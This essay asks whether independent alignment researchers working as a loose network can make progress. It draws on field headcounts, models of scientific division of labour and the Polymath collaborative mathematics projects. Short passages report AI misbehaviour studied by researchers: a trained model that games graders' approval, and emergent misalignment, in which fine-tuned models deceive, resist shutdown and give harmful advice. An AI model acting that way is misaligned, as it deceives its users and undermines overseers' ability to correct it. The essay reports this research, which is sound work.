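# Can a decentralized network of independent researchers make progress on AI alignment?

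## The question, the people and how progress can be judged

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Making a system more capable does not solve this problem. Developers train a language model on a large amount of text, then adjust it by rewarding the answers that human or automated graders prefer. The resulting model can have the aim its developers intended, or it can have a habit of producing whatever graders approve of. These two kinds of model look alike as long as graders can tell good work from bad, but they behave differently on work that nobody can check.

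Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem is left. In the 2010s, many expected to get only one attempt at solving it. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, some have relaxed because training on human text gave models a fair grasp of human values, and because companies improve their models in small steps, which lets researchers learn from failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Jan Leike, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, thought the field was still working "on easy mode", since models were not yet really superhuman. He and several colleagues thought researchers still had to work out how people can oversee systems that understand the work better than they do.

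Much of the early thinking about AI alignment came from people outside AI companies and universities. They lived on small grants or savings and published on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where posts are public and readers vote and comment. They form a decentralized network, in which researchers choose their own problems and share results without central direction. Can such a network make cumulative progress, meaning results that other people check, use and extend? Progress is most in doubt on conceptual problems, where the right question, definition or test of success is still unclear.

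### Who counts as independent

An independent researcher does research without a post at an AI company or a university. The term covers people with very different working lives.

The clearest example of an independent researcher is someone who works alone and lives on grants. John Wentworth, a former data scientist, describes doing this in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He left his job in late 2018 and won his first grant a year later. When he wrote the piece, he was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and spent about a day on each grant application. Wentworth defines independence as being self-employed and having no template to follow, so researchers have to work out which problems matter and how to attack them. He therefore excludes people who are self-employed on paper but work under a mentor or for an alignment organization.

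Other people work in informal online groups, whose members meet on a chat server and divide up a project but have no employer in common. EleutherAI, known for releasing open language models, began like this in 2020 and later became a nonprofit with staff, so an informal group can become a formal organization without changing its subject. *Independent research*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves open whether collaborative work definitely counts as independent, arguably counts, or doesn't count at all.

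Staff at a small nonprofit technically meet the definition of independent, but they are on a payroll, work alongside colleagues and usually have a director who can tell them to stop. Conversely, a philosopher or mathematician who draws a university salary for other work and thinks about alignment on the side has a post and so is not independent. But nobody in alignment directs their work, and it reaches the same forums.

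The answer depends on who counts as part of the network. A good result from a salaried team of five is evidence for small organizations, not for loose coordination among strangers. But a definition that includes only lone grantees excludes most of the ways people outside the big institutions cooperate. The sensible course is to define the network broadly and state which of these arrangements produced each piece of work.

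### How many people there are

The most detailed public count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one) in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in his 2022 count, and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment and also includes, for example, testing models for dangerous abilities and securing them against attack.

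He listed every organization he could find, looked at its team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, and then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at the number of people. He estimated that there were 604 people at 67 active organizations, including 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. An exponential curve through his data rises by 21% a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 730 by the autumn of 2026, but this figure is extrapolated from an old count and can't replace a new one.

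Readers questioned McAleese's estimate of 600 people. One thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese's revisions of past years had all gone upward, and suggested that he was still missing enough people that the true current figure could be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese's partial answer was that he had also changed his model, which now gave each organization its present headcount for every year since its founding and so inflated the early years. How the field is defined matters at least as much. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, estimated that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting the behaviour of models at the companies after their initial training. Counting that work as alignment would nearly double the field.

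The count is much worse for independents because McAleese counted organizations. Someone working alone appears only if he gave that person a row, as he did for Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Wentworth has no row. McAleese's earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) came closer to counting independents. He looked up by hand everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months, and arrived at a group of about 80 he called "Other", more than a quarter of his total for 2022. The group mixed independents with academics and participants in training programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The 2025 table has no such group, so the well-known doubling from 300 to 600 compares counts that cover different sets of people.

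In a 2024 MATS survey, 72 former fellows responded, fewer than half of those approached, and 29% of them (about 21 people) were doing alignment research independently. From these numbers together, I estimate that there are several dozen independent alignment researchers, perhaps somewhat more than a hundred, and neither figure would surprise me.

of that range.

Conceptual research has the fewest people in the table. McAleese lists three active organizations, with eight employees in total, under agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organization in that area, had ten, but McAleese records its technical work as ending in 2024 and lists it afterwards under advocacy. Staff at other organizations also do some conceptual work, but even a few dozen independent researchers could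 be a large share of the people working on these problems.

### Reasons for and against working alone

The main argument for independence is freedom of choice. A person outside the companies has no product to ship, and Wentworth adds that the field needs people who are not committed to the strategies of existing senior researchers, because those strategies are probably not enough. When more people choose for themselves, the field tries more approaches. Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022) argues more narrowly that working alone is a good option when no established organization works on the topic a researcher finds most promising. However, Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives are both biased against ambitious research, and researchers on grants avoid the job incentives but still face the funding ones.

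The drawbacks of working independently include isolation and weak feedback. A former MATS fellow called the independent life "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Wentworth, who warmly recommends independent research, concedes that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining what is wrong with an idea takes so much work. *Independent research* notes that even good independent work gets less attention than equally good work from an organization, because nobody passes it around. AI companies also keep the weights of their strongest models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so outsiders can query these models but can't look inside them. This hurts experimenters far more than theorists.

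Hobbhahn also suggests that people whose skills fall short of what an institution would hire may not do very successful research alone either. If many independent researchers are in that position, their results would look poor even if independence itself did no harm. Comparing them with company researchers would therefore not show whether independence or weaker skills were the cause.

### Why conceptual progress is hard to measure

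Wentworth calls alignment pre-paradigmatic, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose members do not yet agree on its basic problems, methods and standards. Kuhn's example was optics before Newton, when each writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations" and argued with rival schools as much as he studied light. Wentworth thinks this suits independent researchers because finding the right way to frame the problem is part of the job, and an employer's existing agenda gets in the way. The lack of agreement also slows the work, because every researcher must explain and defend a whole outlook before anyone can use their results.

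The label fits less well than it did in 2021, when Wentworth described alignment as mostly a problem about technology that did not exist yet. Experimenters now have capable models to study and a growing set of shared methods. One of these is the "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can test remedies on it. Researchers still disagree on conceptual questions, and also on how much they disagree. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that the people its organizers had talked to had very different ideas of where the alignment community stood.

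Three kinds of result show how this affects the measurement of progress. The first is a theorem. If an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers, a trader can repeat the same three swaps forever and collect three pennies each round. Anyone can check this argument, and so can a proof assistant such as Lean, which is software that verifies every step of a formal proof. But no software can establish that the AI systems people worry about will have the kind of preferences the theorem describes, which is often the main dispute in alignment.

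An experimental result can be checked in a different way, by repeating the experiment. Researchers at Truthful AI (a nonprofit with about three people on McAleese's list) and elsewhere have studied emergent misalignment. A language model given further training on one narrow antisocial task may then deceive, resist shutdown and give harmful advice, although nobody trained it to. Another team can repeat the procedure on another model and see whether the effect appears. Arb Research report that the finding quickly led to a lot of further work. People may still disagree about the cause, but they are trying to explain the same effect.

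Clarifying a question can also be a form of progress. In 2019 several leading AI researchers debated whether anyone could ever get an AI to understand human values. Language models then turned out to understand them fairly well, but the worry remained. It became easier to distinguish whether a system knows what people want from whether that knowledge governs what it does. Separating these questions looks like progress, because people no longer mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. But nobody has proved that this is the right way to divide the problem, and someone who had always kept the questions separate could fairly say that nothing was discovered. Such a clarification can be judged only by what people manage to do with it, which may take years.

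In the meantime the field relies on expert judgement, and the experts know its limits. In the discussion under *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth recalled discussing with Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, how each would judge grant applications. They expected to mostly agree on which applications deserved any money but to rank the good ones very differently. This was an untested guess about their own judgement. If they were right, experts can weed out hopeless proposals but can't tell which of the remaining research agendas (linked sets of questions that people pursue for years) is the best.

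Counting output does not solve this problem. In McAleese's fit to Alignment Forum posting in 2022, the number of people who wrote *X* posts in six months was about 80/*X*^2.3, which gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and six with three. He warned that more posts does not necessarily mean faster progress. Surveys of the literature are biased in a different way. Arb Research tries to include early, hard-to-describe work, but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

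One commenter on Wentworth's essay concluded that the field should try to stop being pre-paradigmatic, work directly on technical problems and become an ordinary academic subject, because able researchers avoid work whose progress they cannot measure. He was right that staying at the level of research agendas for too long is a danger. But measurable problems are not always the important ones, and a field that moved to them too early could make steady progress on the wrong problems.

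### Three questions for every case

Three simple questions apply to both a theorem and a clarified question, although no single score can compare the two. The same questions apply to work in mathematics or physics as well as in alignment.

1. Did other people build on the work? Votes and praise are weak evidence. It counts for more if someone other than the author used the definition in a proof, reran the experiment, or extended the argument to a case the author had not considered.

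2. Could anyone catch a wrong claim, and if so, who? The answer may be a proof assistant, a rival laboratory, a paid referee or a handful of friends who share the author's assumptions. This matters because a close circle can build on a shared mistake for years, and from outside its output would look cumulative.

3. Could newcomers learn to contribute? Research depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that are hard to write down and that people mostly learn by working with someone who has them. If only the founder of an approach can use it, the approach is unlikely to outlast the founder's interest.

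Byrnes's own start, which he described under Wentworth's essay, suggests what a good answer to the last question involves. He took up alignment in 2019 as a hobby alongside a full-time job, hoping at most to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He had others, blogged about them for a year, and applied for a grant. The fund turned him down but told him exactly what was missing, and a different funder made him an offer a few months later. At each stage he could find out that he was wrong or what he lacked. But he succeeded, and people who gave up after their first bad ideas seldom write about it.

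## What models and statistics say about researchers who work apart

Careers like Byrnes's can't show whether a network as a whole makes good use of its people. Philosophers have studied that question with small mathematical models of research communities, and other researchers have looked for patterns in databases of millions of papers. Nearly all of this work is about ordinary science, so its findings may not all apply to people who share neither an employer nor a project.

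### Dividing people between methods

If all the scientists in a field choose the approach that looks most promising, nobody tries the others. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that this can be reasonable for each scientist and bad for the field. One of his examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they did, even if theirs was the weaker theory on the evidence of the time.

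To see how much a field can gain, suppose ten researchers want to solve one problem and have two methods. If *n* people work on a method, its probability of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5^*n*) for method 1 and 0.3(1 − 0.5^*n*) for method 2. Adding people can't raise these probabilities above 0.6 and 0.3, and each extra person closes half the remaining gap.

With all ten people on method 1, the chance of success is about 0.60. With six on method 1 and four on method 2, the separate chances are 0.59 and 0.28. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.41 × 0.72), or about 0.71, and no other split of ten people does better. The tenth person on method 1 adds less than 0.001 to its chances, while the first person on method 2 takes it from zero to 0.15. (Kitcher made the simpler assumption that the two methods never both succeed. The chances then just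 add up, to 0.87 for this split, and dividing the group still wins.)

But someone has to choose method 2. A researcher who ignores what colleagues are doing sees that one person working alone has a 0.30 chance of success with method 1 and 0.15 with method 2, and picks method 1. Kitcher's answer was that ambition can lead some researchers to switch. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. With all ten on method 1, each has a 6% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to method 2 raises their own chance to 15%. A second and a third person also gain by switching, but a fourth would lose. The group settles with seven on method 1 and three on method 2, which gives about a 0.70 chance of success, very close to the best possible, without anyone directing it.

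Science already has a prize like this in the priority rule, which gives the credit to the first person to make a discovery and almost none to someone who was a month behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way to spread resources over research programs, and argues that it suits that purpose especially well. Each newcomer to a crowded program has little chance of being first, so an ambitious person has a reason to go elsewhere. But *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence relies on strong assumptions about whether findings hold up when someone repeats the work, and that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from repeating it.

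Wentworth's case for independence, that the field needs people who aren't committed to senior researchers' strategies, is close to Kitcher's point about du Toit. But Kitcher also described a case where free choice fails because some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. In a field of a hundred people with the same ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, a method might need twenty people to reach its ceiling. On the S-shaped curve Kitcher used for such cases, one person working alone on method 2 has about a 0.2% chance of winning the prize, while someone who stays with the others on method 1 has a 0.6% chance. So nobody leaves, although the field could move twenty people to method 2 without lowering method 1's chance of success.

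Kitcher's remedy was "a certain amount of local autocracy", meaning a laboratory director who switches methods and takes the graduate students along. If ten people switch together, each has a 1.5% chance of the prize. Independent researchers have no director, so they have to persuade one another. That isn't hard in this example, since even three people would do very slightly better by switching together. The number needed could be much higher for a method that requires expensive equipment or years of preparation.

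A more serious difficulty for conceptual work is Kitcher's assumption that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, which was the problem in his story. On a conceptual problem, a group can announce a solution that nobody outside the group accepts, which leaves it unclear who has won the prize. When Kitcher extended his argument to rival theories, he assumed that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is true, and he called this very optimistic. He admitted in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible. It is still sensible for researchers to spread out across approaches when nobody knows which one is right. It is much less clear that seeking credit will lead them to do so, because people can earn credit by persuading readers of something false.

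### Who sees whose results

The researchers in Kitcher's model choose methods but don't learn from each other as they work. Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, added that learning in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). He used a model borrowed from two economists to study whether a community does better when everyone sees everyone else's results.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a story about doctors. Ten doctors know that drug A works for half of their patients. They also know that a new drug, B, works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, but not which. In fact B is the better drug. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give B to 1,000 patients each, and the others give A to 1,000 patients each.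 Each doctor then uses her own results and those of her neighbours in the network to revise her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Only trials of B produce new evidence. If at some point every doctor prefers A, nobody tries B again, and the group uses the worse drug permanently. Bad luck can easily cause this because the two drugs are so similar. Even though B is better, it will help fewer than 500 patients in about 46% of batches of 1,000.

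When everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky batches can lead the whole group to abandon B at once. If the doctors are instead arranged in a ring, each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours. An unlucky batch then reaches only three people, and someone on the other side of the ring probably keeps using B. Her results slowly bring the others back to it. Zollman found that sparse networks of this kind take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the truth.

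This result seems to favor a scattered network of researchers, and other philosophers have cited it to suggest that scientists can know too much about each other's work, but it depends on the numbers Zollman chose. Rosenstock and colleagues varied those numbers, running at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The ring also made little difference to the accuracy of larger groups. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the fully connected group found the better drug in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. In most fields, a gain of less than one percentage point would not justify waiting a hundred times as long, though it might where a mistake would be irreversible.

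Sparse communication helps most when a few people with little data compare options that are hard to tell apart. Conceptual alignment research seems to fit this description, since very few people do it. But it doesn't follow that alignment researchers should read each other less. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it is odd to share less data when data are scarce. They prefer other remedies, such as researchers stubborn enough to keep investigating an option that looks worse. They also discuss a related model in which people sometimes try the less favoured option on purpose. When people did this often, the fully connected network did better than the ring. Independent researchers may already be stubborn enough, in which case they lose little by publishing everything.

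In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that variety matters mainly on hard problems. In several laboratory experiments he cites, volunteers searched for the best of many options, and limited information sometimes improved the group's performance because people tried more different things. The drawbacks he lists include slower agreement and, with some ways of preserving variety, a community that splits into opposing camps. People left to themselves may also explore too little, because someone who spends a year on an unpopular idea does all the work while everyone learns from the result.

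Both the original model and the reply to it depend on feedback. Each batch of patients provides a little evidence about which drug is better, and over enough rounds the evidence favors the better one. Variety helps in these models because it is temporary, keeping both options open until enough evidence has accumulated. Conceptual problems often have no comparable source of feedback. Without it, a sparse network would be as likely to preserve bad ideas as good ones, and the result could look like Kuhn's example of optics before Newton.

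Another model in Zollman's review may be closer to how people discuss conceptual questions, because its members share verdicts instead of data. Each person privately draws three marbles from a bag, then they take turns announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Someone who draws two blue marbles and one red would say "blue" if she were alone. But if everyone before her has said "red", she can infer that the first person drew at least two reds. That at least cancels out her own draw, and the later announcements tip the evidence toward red, so she also says "red" and nobody learns what she drew. The group can settle on the wrong colour even though everyone reasons correctly and their marbles, taken together, pointed to the right one. Groups in laboratory experiments mostly behave this way. Researchers who report only that an agenda seems hopeless, without their reasons, invite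 this kind of error however many people they are in touch with. It would help if people wrote down their own view before reading anyone else's.

### Teams in different cities

The largest body of data on working apart concerns scientists who write papers together from different places. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million papers published from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents filed from 1976 to 2020 to find out whether distant teams make fewer breakthroughs. They measured breakthroughs with the disruption score.

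The score rests on a simple idea. If later papers cite a paper but ignore the work it built on, the paper has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, the paper has probably extended it. To calculate the score, count the later papers that cite the paper but none of its references (*F*), the later papers that cite both (*B*), and the later papers that cite its references but not the paper itself (*R*). The score is then

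*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

and runs from −1 to 1. A paper with *F* = 6, *B* = 2 and *R* = 12 scores 4/20, or 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, among the highest of all, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

In the raw data, 28% of papers by teams in one city had a score above zero, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. For patents, the share fell from 67% to 55%. But distant teams also differ from local ones in field, period, size and much else. When Lin and colleagues controlled for these differences and for the individual authors, the share for papers fell from 20.4% to 19.5%. About one of the original six percentage points therefore remained, and the other five seem to reflect who works remotely, on what and when.

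Lin and colleagues' data on who does what within a team are more relevant to conceptual work. The data come from almost 90,000 author contribution statements in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. When the same scientist moved from a local team to a remote one, the chance of helping to conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the chance of performing experiments hardly changed (42% and 43%). In local teams, a difference in seniority, measured by citations, made little difference to how likely two authors were to conceive the research together. In remote teams, that likelihood fell from 33% for equals to 23% for the most unequal pairs, which is a bad sign for mentoring at a distance.

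Lin and colleagues explain this by tacit knowledge. Early ideas are hard to put into words, and people work them out more easily in person. Later the work becomes explicit enough to divide up and send. This is plausible, but another explanation is that people often join distant projects to supply one thing the project needs, like a data set or a statistical technique. They would then contribute less to the original idea even if distance made no difference to conversation.

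Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, found that the penalty for working apart may have gone away. They studied almost 13 million teams between 1961 and 2020, following groups who first worked at one institution and later at several. They called a team disruptive if its score was in the top 10%. Once a team's members worked at different institutions, its chance of disruptive work in a given year was on average 0.6 percentage points lower, compared with a usual chance of about 10%. The penalty was clear in every period up to 2010. The estimated effect for the 2010s as a whole was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and teams that had separated had a statistically significant advantage only after 2015. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better tools, such as video calls and shared documents. The penalty was also smaller for researchers in countries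 with more broadband connections, though this evidence was weaker.

The two studies share an author, Frey, but are hard to reconcile, because Lin and colleagues report that remote teams did worse in all periods. Different definitions may explain some of the conflict. Lin and colleagues would count two people at different universities in Boston as a local team, while Chen and colleagues would count them as distributed. A score just above zero is also a much lower threshold than the top 10%. The safest reading is that distance carried a small penalty for most of the last sixty years, and that it is uncertain whether it still does.

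### Team size and the trouble with the score

In 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans reported in *Nature* that small teams disrupt science and technology while large teams develop existing ideas. This is the best-known finding about the disruption score, and it seems encouraging for people who work alone. Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that, for scientific papers, the finding is largely a product of how the score works.

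Larger teams cite more references, and a longer reference list lowers the score by itself. If the paper that scored 0.2 had ten more references, one of the six later papers that cited it but none of its original references might turn out to cite a new one. *F* would then fall to 5 and *B* would rise to 3. Citations to the new references might also raise *R* from 12 to 32. The score would then be 2/40, or 0.05, although the discovery is the same.

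Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until the reference lists were as short as those in single-author papers, then recalculated the disruption scores, which now rose with team size. They also designed a new score that compares a paper with its references one at a time and averages the results. Single authors averaged 0.19 on this score, and teams of ten or more averaged 0.25.

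To compare the scores, they checked whether each ranks famous papers above ordinary ones. When one Nobel Prize paper and one ordinary paper were picked at random, the old score ranked the prize paper higher 73% of the time, and the new one did so 98% of the time. For papers on *Science* magazine's list of breakthroughs of the year, the old score did worse than chance, ranking them above ordinary papers only 26% of the time.

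These numbers are impressive, but the new score depends on how many citations a paper has, and famous papers have a lot. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a paper, 200 of them also cite a given reference, and another 300 cite only the reference. The comparison gives (800 − 200)/1,300, or 0.46. If only ten papers cited the paper, and two of them also cited the reference, it would give (8 − 2)/310, or 0.02. So prize-winning papers would score well even if the score mostly measured popularity, and larger teams' papers also tend to be more popular. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list can't explain their result, but this doesn't rule out popularity. They also say they haven't shown that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

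*The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) had already used simulations to show that a longer reference list is more likely to include a very highly cited paper, which raises *R* and pushes the score toward zero whatever the new paper achieved. In the regressions of *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts in scholarly citation practice* (2024), papers with twenty authors score well below papers with one, but slightly above them once the analysis controls for reference lists and citations. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) defends the score, replying that it depends on how often the most cited reference has been cited, and that the length of the list has no further effect once the analysis controls for this. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a longer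 list is more likely to contain a highly cited paper.

The same defence recommends looking only at whether a score is above or below zero, which reduces the influence of the length of the reference list. Lin and colleagues did this in their comparison of distances. It solves the problem of a larger *R*, which can shrink a score but can't change its sign. It doesn't help when extra references move papers from *F* to *B*, and Huang and Xie found that the average score turns negative at about eleven references. Lin and colleagues don't name list length among the controls in their main text. They are better protected by their count of papers that introduced new scientific terms, which doesn't use citations and showed a similar pattern. The claim that science as a whole has become less disruptive has comparable support. According to *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), nearly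 100 studies have found that decline, some of them without citation data.

The evidence on team size no longer favours small groups, but it is too early to say that it favours large ones. Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, suggest that it may be more useful to ask what a team builds on. In 53.8 million papers, they measured how often the works in a paper's reference list cite one another. Small teams, teams in one place and newly formed teams were more likely to combine works that didn't cite one another, which partly explained their higher disruption scores. Papers that combined such works received fewer citations, and received them later. This citation finding doesn't depend on the disruption score, which is disputed. An independent researcher who connects two separate literatures may therefore wait years for anyone to build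 on the result, and a funder who looks only at early reactions could mistake the delay for failure.

### What applies to people with no shared project

None of these databases closely matches a network of independent researchers. The remote teams shared a project and finished it, whereas most members of a network never write anything together, and their forum posts aren't comparable to journal articles. Single authors are also a poor match, because a mathematician who publishes alone usually has colleagues nearby, a weekly seminar and students who question their work, while someone on a personal grant may have none of these. The statistics probably understate how isolated such a person is.

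The finding about conceiving research is the most likely to carry over, because conceptual researchers spend most of their time at that stage. If early ideas do need close conversation, it would make sense for two or three people who know each other well to develop an idea and then send it to the wider network for criticism. The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that video calls can now support such a group, but the teams they studied had worked at the same institution before separating. Independent researchers who first met in a fellowship or a shared office resemble those teams much more than strangers on a forum do.

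The models support giving researchers free choice only up to a point, because dividing the work helps only when there are enough people. With two researchers instead of ten in the example above, both should work on method 1, which gives a 0.45 chance of success, compared with 0.41 if they split up. With three or more, it is better to put someone on method 2. Alignment has many proposed approaches and few people outside the large organizations, so independent researchers could easily spread themselves too thin. Someone working alone on an agenda adds variety to the field, but has nobody nearby who knows the work well enough to find its mistakes or extend it.

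## Open online mathematics

Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof, so a scattered group can tell whether it has solved a mathematical problem. This makes mathematics an easy test of loose coordination. If strangers couldn't work together on mathematics, they would be unlikely to make progress on conceptual problems.

### A proof written in blog comments

On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medal winner, asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematics together in public. Crowds had already helped with projects that divide into thousands of small jobs, such as the search for large primes. Gowers was curious about problems that don't divide naturally, the kind that one to three people usually tackle. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whose essay on online science had helped prompt the post, reproduced most of it with his own comments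 in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*

Gowers saw two possible advantages in having many people work on a problem together. Solving a problem sometimes takes a lucky idea, and a larger group has more chances of finding one. People also know different things, so someone in the group may see at once that a proposed step is false, while a person working alone could take weeks to discover the error.

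Timothy Gowers drew up twelve rules for collaborating on mathematics online. Comments should be short and easy to follow, and half-formed ideas were welcome even if probably wrong. Anyone who thought they could answer a question by working alone for two weeks should instead explain why it looked feasible and let the group try. Technical results should be stated briefly, so that others could use them without understanding the proof. Any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym, even if only a few people had supplied the main ideas.

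The obvious worry was that someone would take the group's ideas and publish first. Gowers replied that every comment would be public and dated, so people would be afraid to hold back a good idea in case someone else posted it first and got the credit.

The problem he chose was the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is easiest to picture on a noughts and crosses board. The nine squares are labelled by row and column, from 11 to 33. Each line comes from a pattern with at least one wildcard, x, where every x is set to 1, then to 2, then to 3. The pattern 2x gives 21, 22 and 23, the middle row, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. No pattern gives the other diagonal, so it doesn't count as a line. A player can fill six squares without completing a line by leaving 11, 23 and 32 empty. Seven is impossible, because with only two empty squares at least one row would be full.

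Longer strings work the same way in more dimensions. The string 11321 labels one cell of a five-dimensional board, and 1x3x1 is a pattern on that board. The theorem states that for any fraction *δ* above zero, once the number of dimensions *n* is large enough, every set of at least *δ* × 3^*n* cells contains a line.

Mathematicians had already proved this with ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. But that proof gave no way to calculate how many dimensions are enough, according to a talk abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I*. Gowers wanted either a more elementary proof of one special case, using an approach he had in mind, or an explanation of why that approach failed.

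The discussion opened on 1 February. The first replies included those of Jason Dyer, a high school teacher in Arizona, and Terence Tao, another Fields Medal winner (Mathematical Association of America, 2009). On 10 March, after 37 days, Gowers announced that the group had probably solved the problem. Their proof covered the whole theorem and took a different route from the one he had suggested. Gowers and Nielsen counted 27 people and about 800 comments in that time, in a *Nature* article excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009). *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) reports that by the seventh week Gowers's and Tao's blogs had more than 1,000 mathematical comments, with notable contributions from 23 people.

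Writing up the proof took until October, when Polymath (2009) released it as *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*. By then Tim Austin, a mathematician outside the group, had already released a different proof and cited the project as crucial to his work.

### Who did the work

Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) put the core at six people, all professional mathematicians. A high school teacher could take part, but the project is weak evidence about what people without academic posts can do.

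Cranshaw and Kittur's *The polymath project* (2011) used the project's own list of milestones and the references between comments to assess whose contributions mattered. Pease, Martin and colleagues summarise the results in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (2020). Gowers and Tao were clearly leaders, and perhaps a third person was too. They summarised progress, judged what was relevant and decided where the discussion should go next. Some people wrote very few comments, but those comments turned out to be very important. Senior mathematicians, as measured by their citations, contributed neither more comments nor more important ones. But nearly all the core members had joined at the start, and Cranshaw and Kittur thought the growing amount of technical material kept later arrivals out.

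Participation in later projects was just as uneven. The first project and four later ones had between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of these five, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts, and in the other, the most active 20% did. Original ideas came from a wider group. One way to identify them is to find posts that introduced mathematical terms that later posts also used. In three projects, the most active contributors wrote more than their share of these posts, but in the fifth Polymath project, occasional contributors did. This measure doesn't distinguish good ideas from bad ones that many people discussed.

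The number of posts also grew faster than the number of people. A day with twice as many participants typically had about 2.75 times as many posts. An exciting step forward would bring in more people and more posts at once, so this pattern doesn't show that an audience makes the core more productive.

*But this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* (Barany, 2010) describes how participants managed more than twenty comments a day by numbering them, splitting the discussion into threads and repeatedly rewriting summaries. Gowers's and Tao's running assessments helped everyone else see which ideas were worth pursuing. Tao led the calculations for small numbers of dimensions and Gowers led the general proof, but attempts to divide either part further mostly failed.

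Even the rule against going away to think was relaxed after the first project. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* allow one person to think hard or calculate away from the blog when that is the best way forward, as long as they tell the others. This fits the suggestion from the research on remote teams that one or a few people should develop an idea before the wider network criticises it.

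### When a project stalls

Mathematicians had started sixteen Polymath projects by 2022, and about six had led to a peer-reviewed paper. Participants abandoned most of the others early. Pease and colleagues say these projects failed because nobody found the necessary mathematical breakthrough. Barany thought the success of later projects depended on keeping enough people involved. These explanations are hard to separate, since people leave when nobody has a new idea.

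Polymath5, which began in 2010, shows how a failed project can still be useful. It took up the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns infinite lists in which every entry is +1 or −1. For a given step size, say 3, you add up the third entry, the sixth, the ninth and so on, stopping wherever you like. The group tried and failed to determine whether there is a list for which all such sums, for every step size and stopping point, stay between the same fixed limits.

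In 2015 Tao proved that no such list exists. Oxford University Press' *The final piece of the puzzle* describes how he got there. Tao had taken part in Polymath5, and his paper acknowledged its role. He also drew on work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, and on Uwe Stroinski's suggestion that a recent paper by Matomäki, Radziwiłł and Tao might be connected to the problem. Anyone who had judged Polymath5 after two or three years would have called it a failure. But because Tao had taken part in it, his later use of it doesn't show that a stranger could have picked up the abandoned work from the blog.

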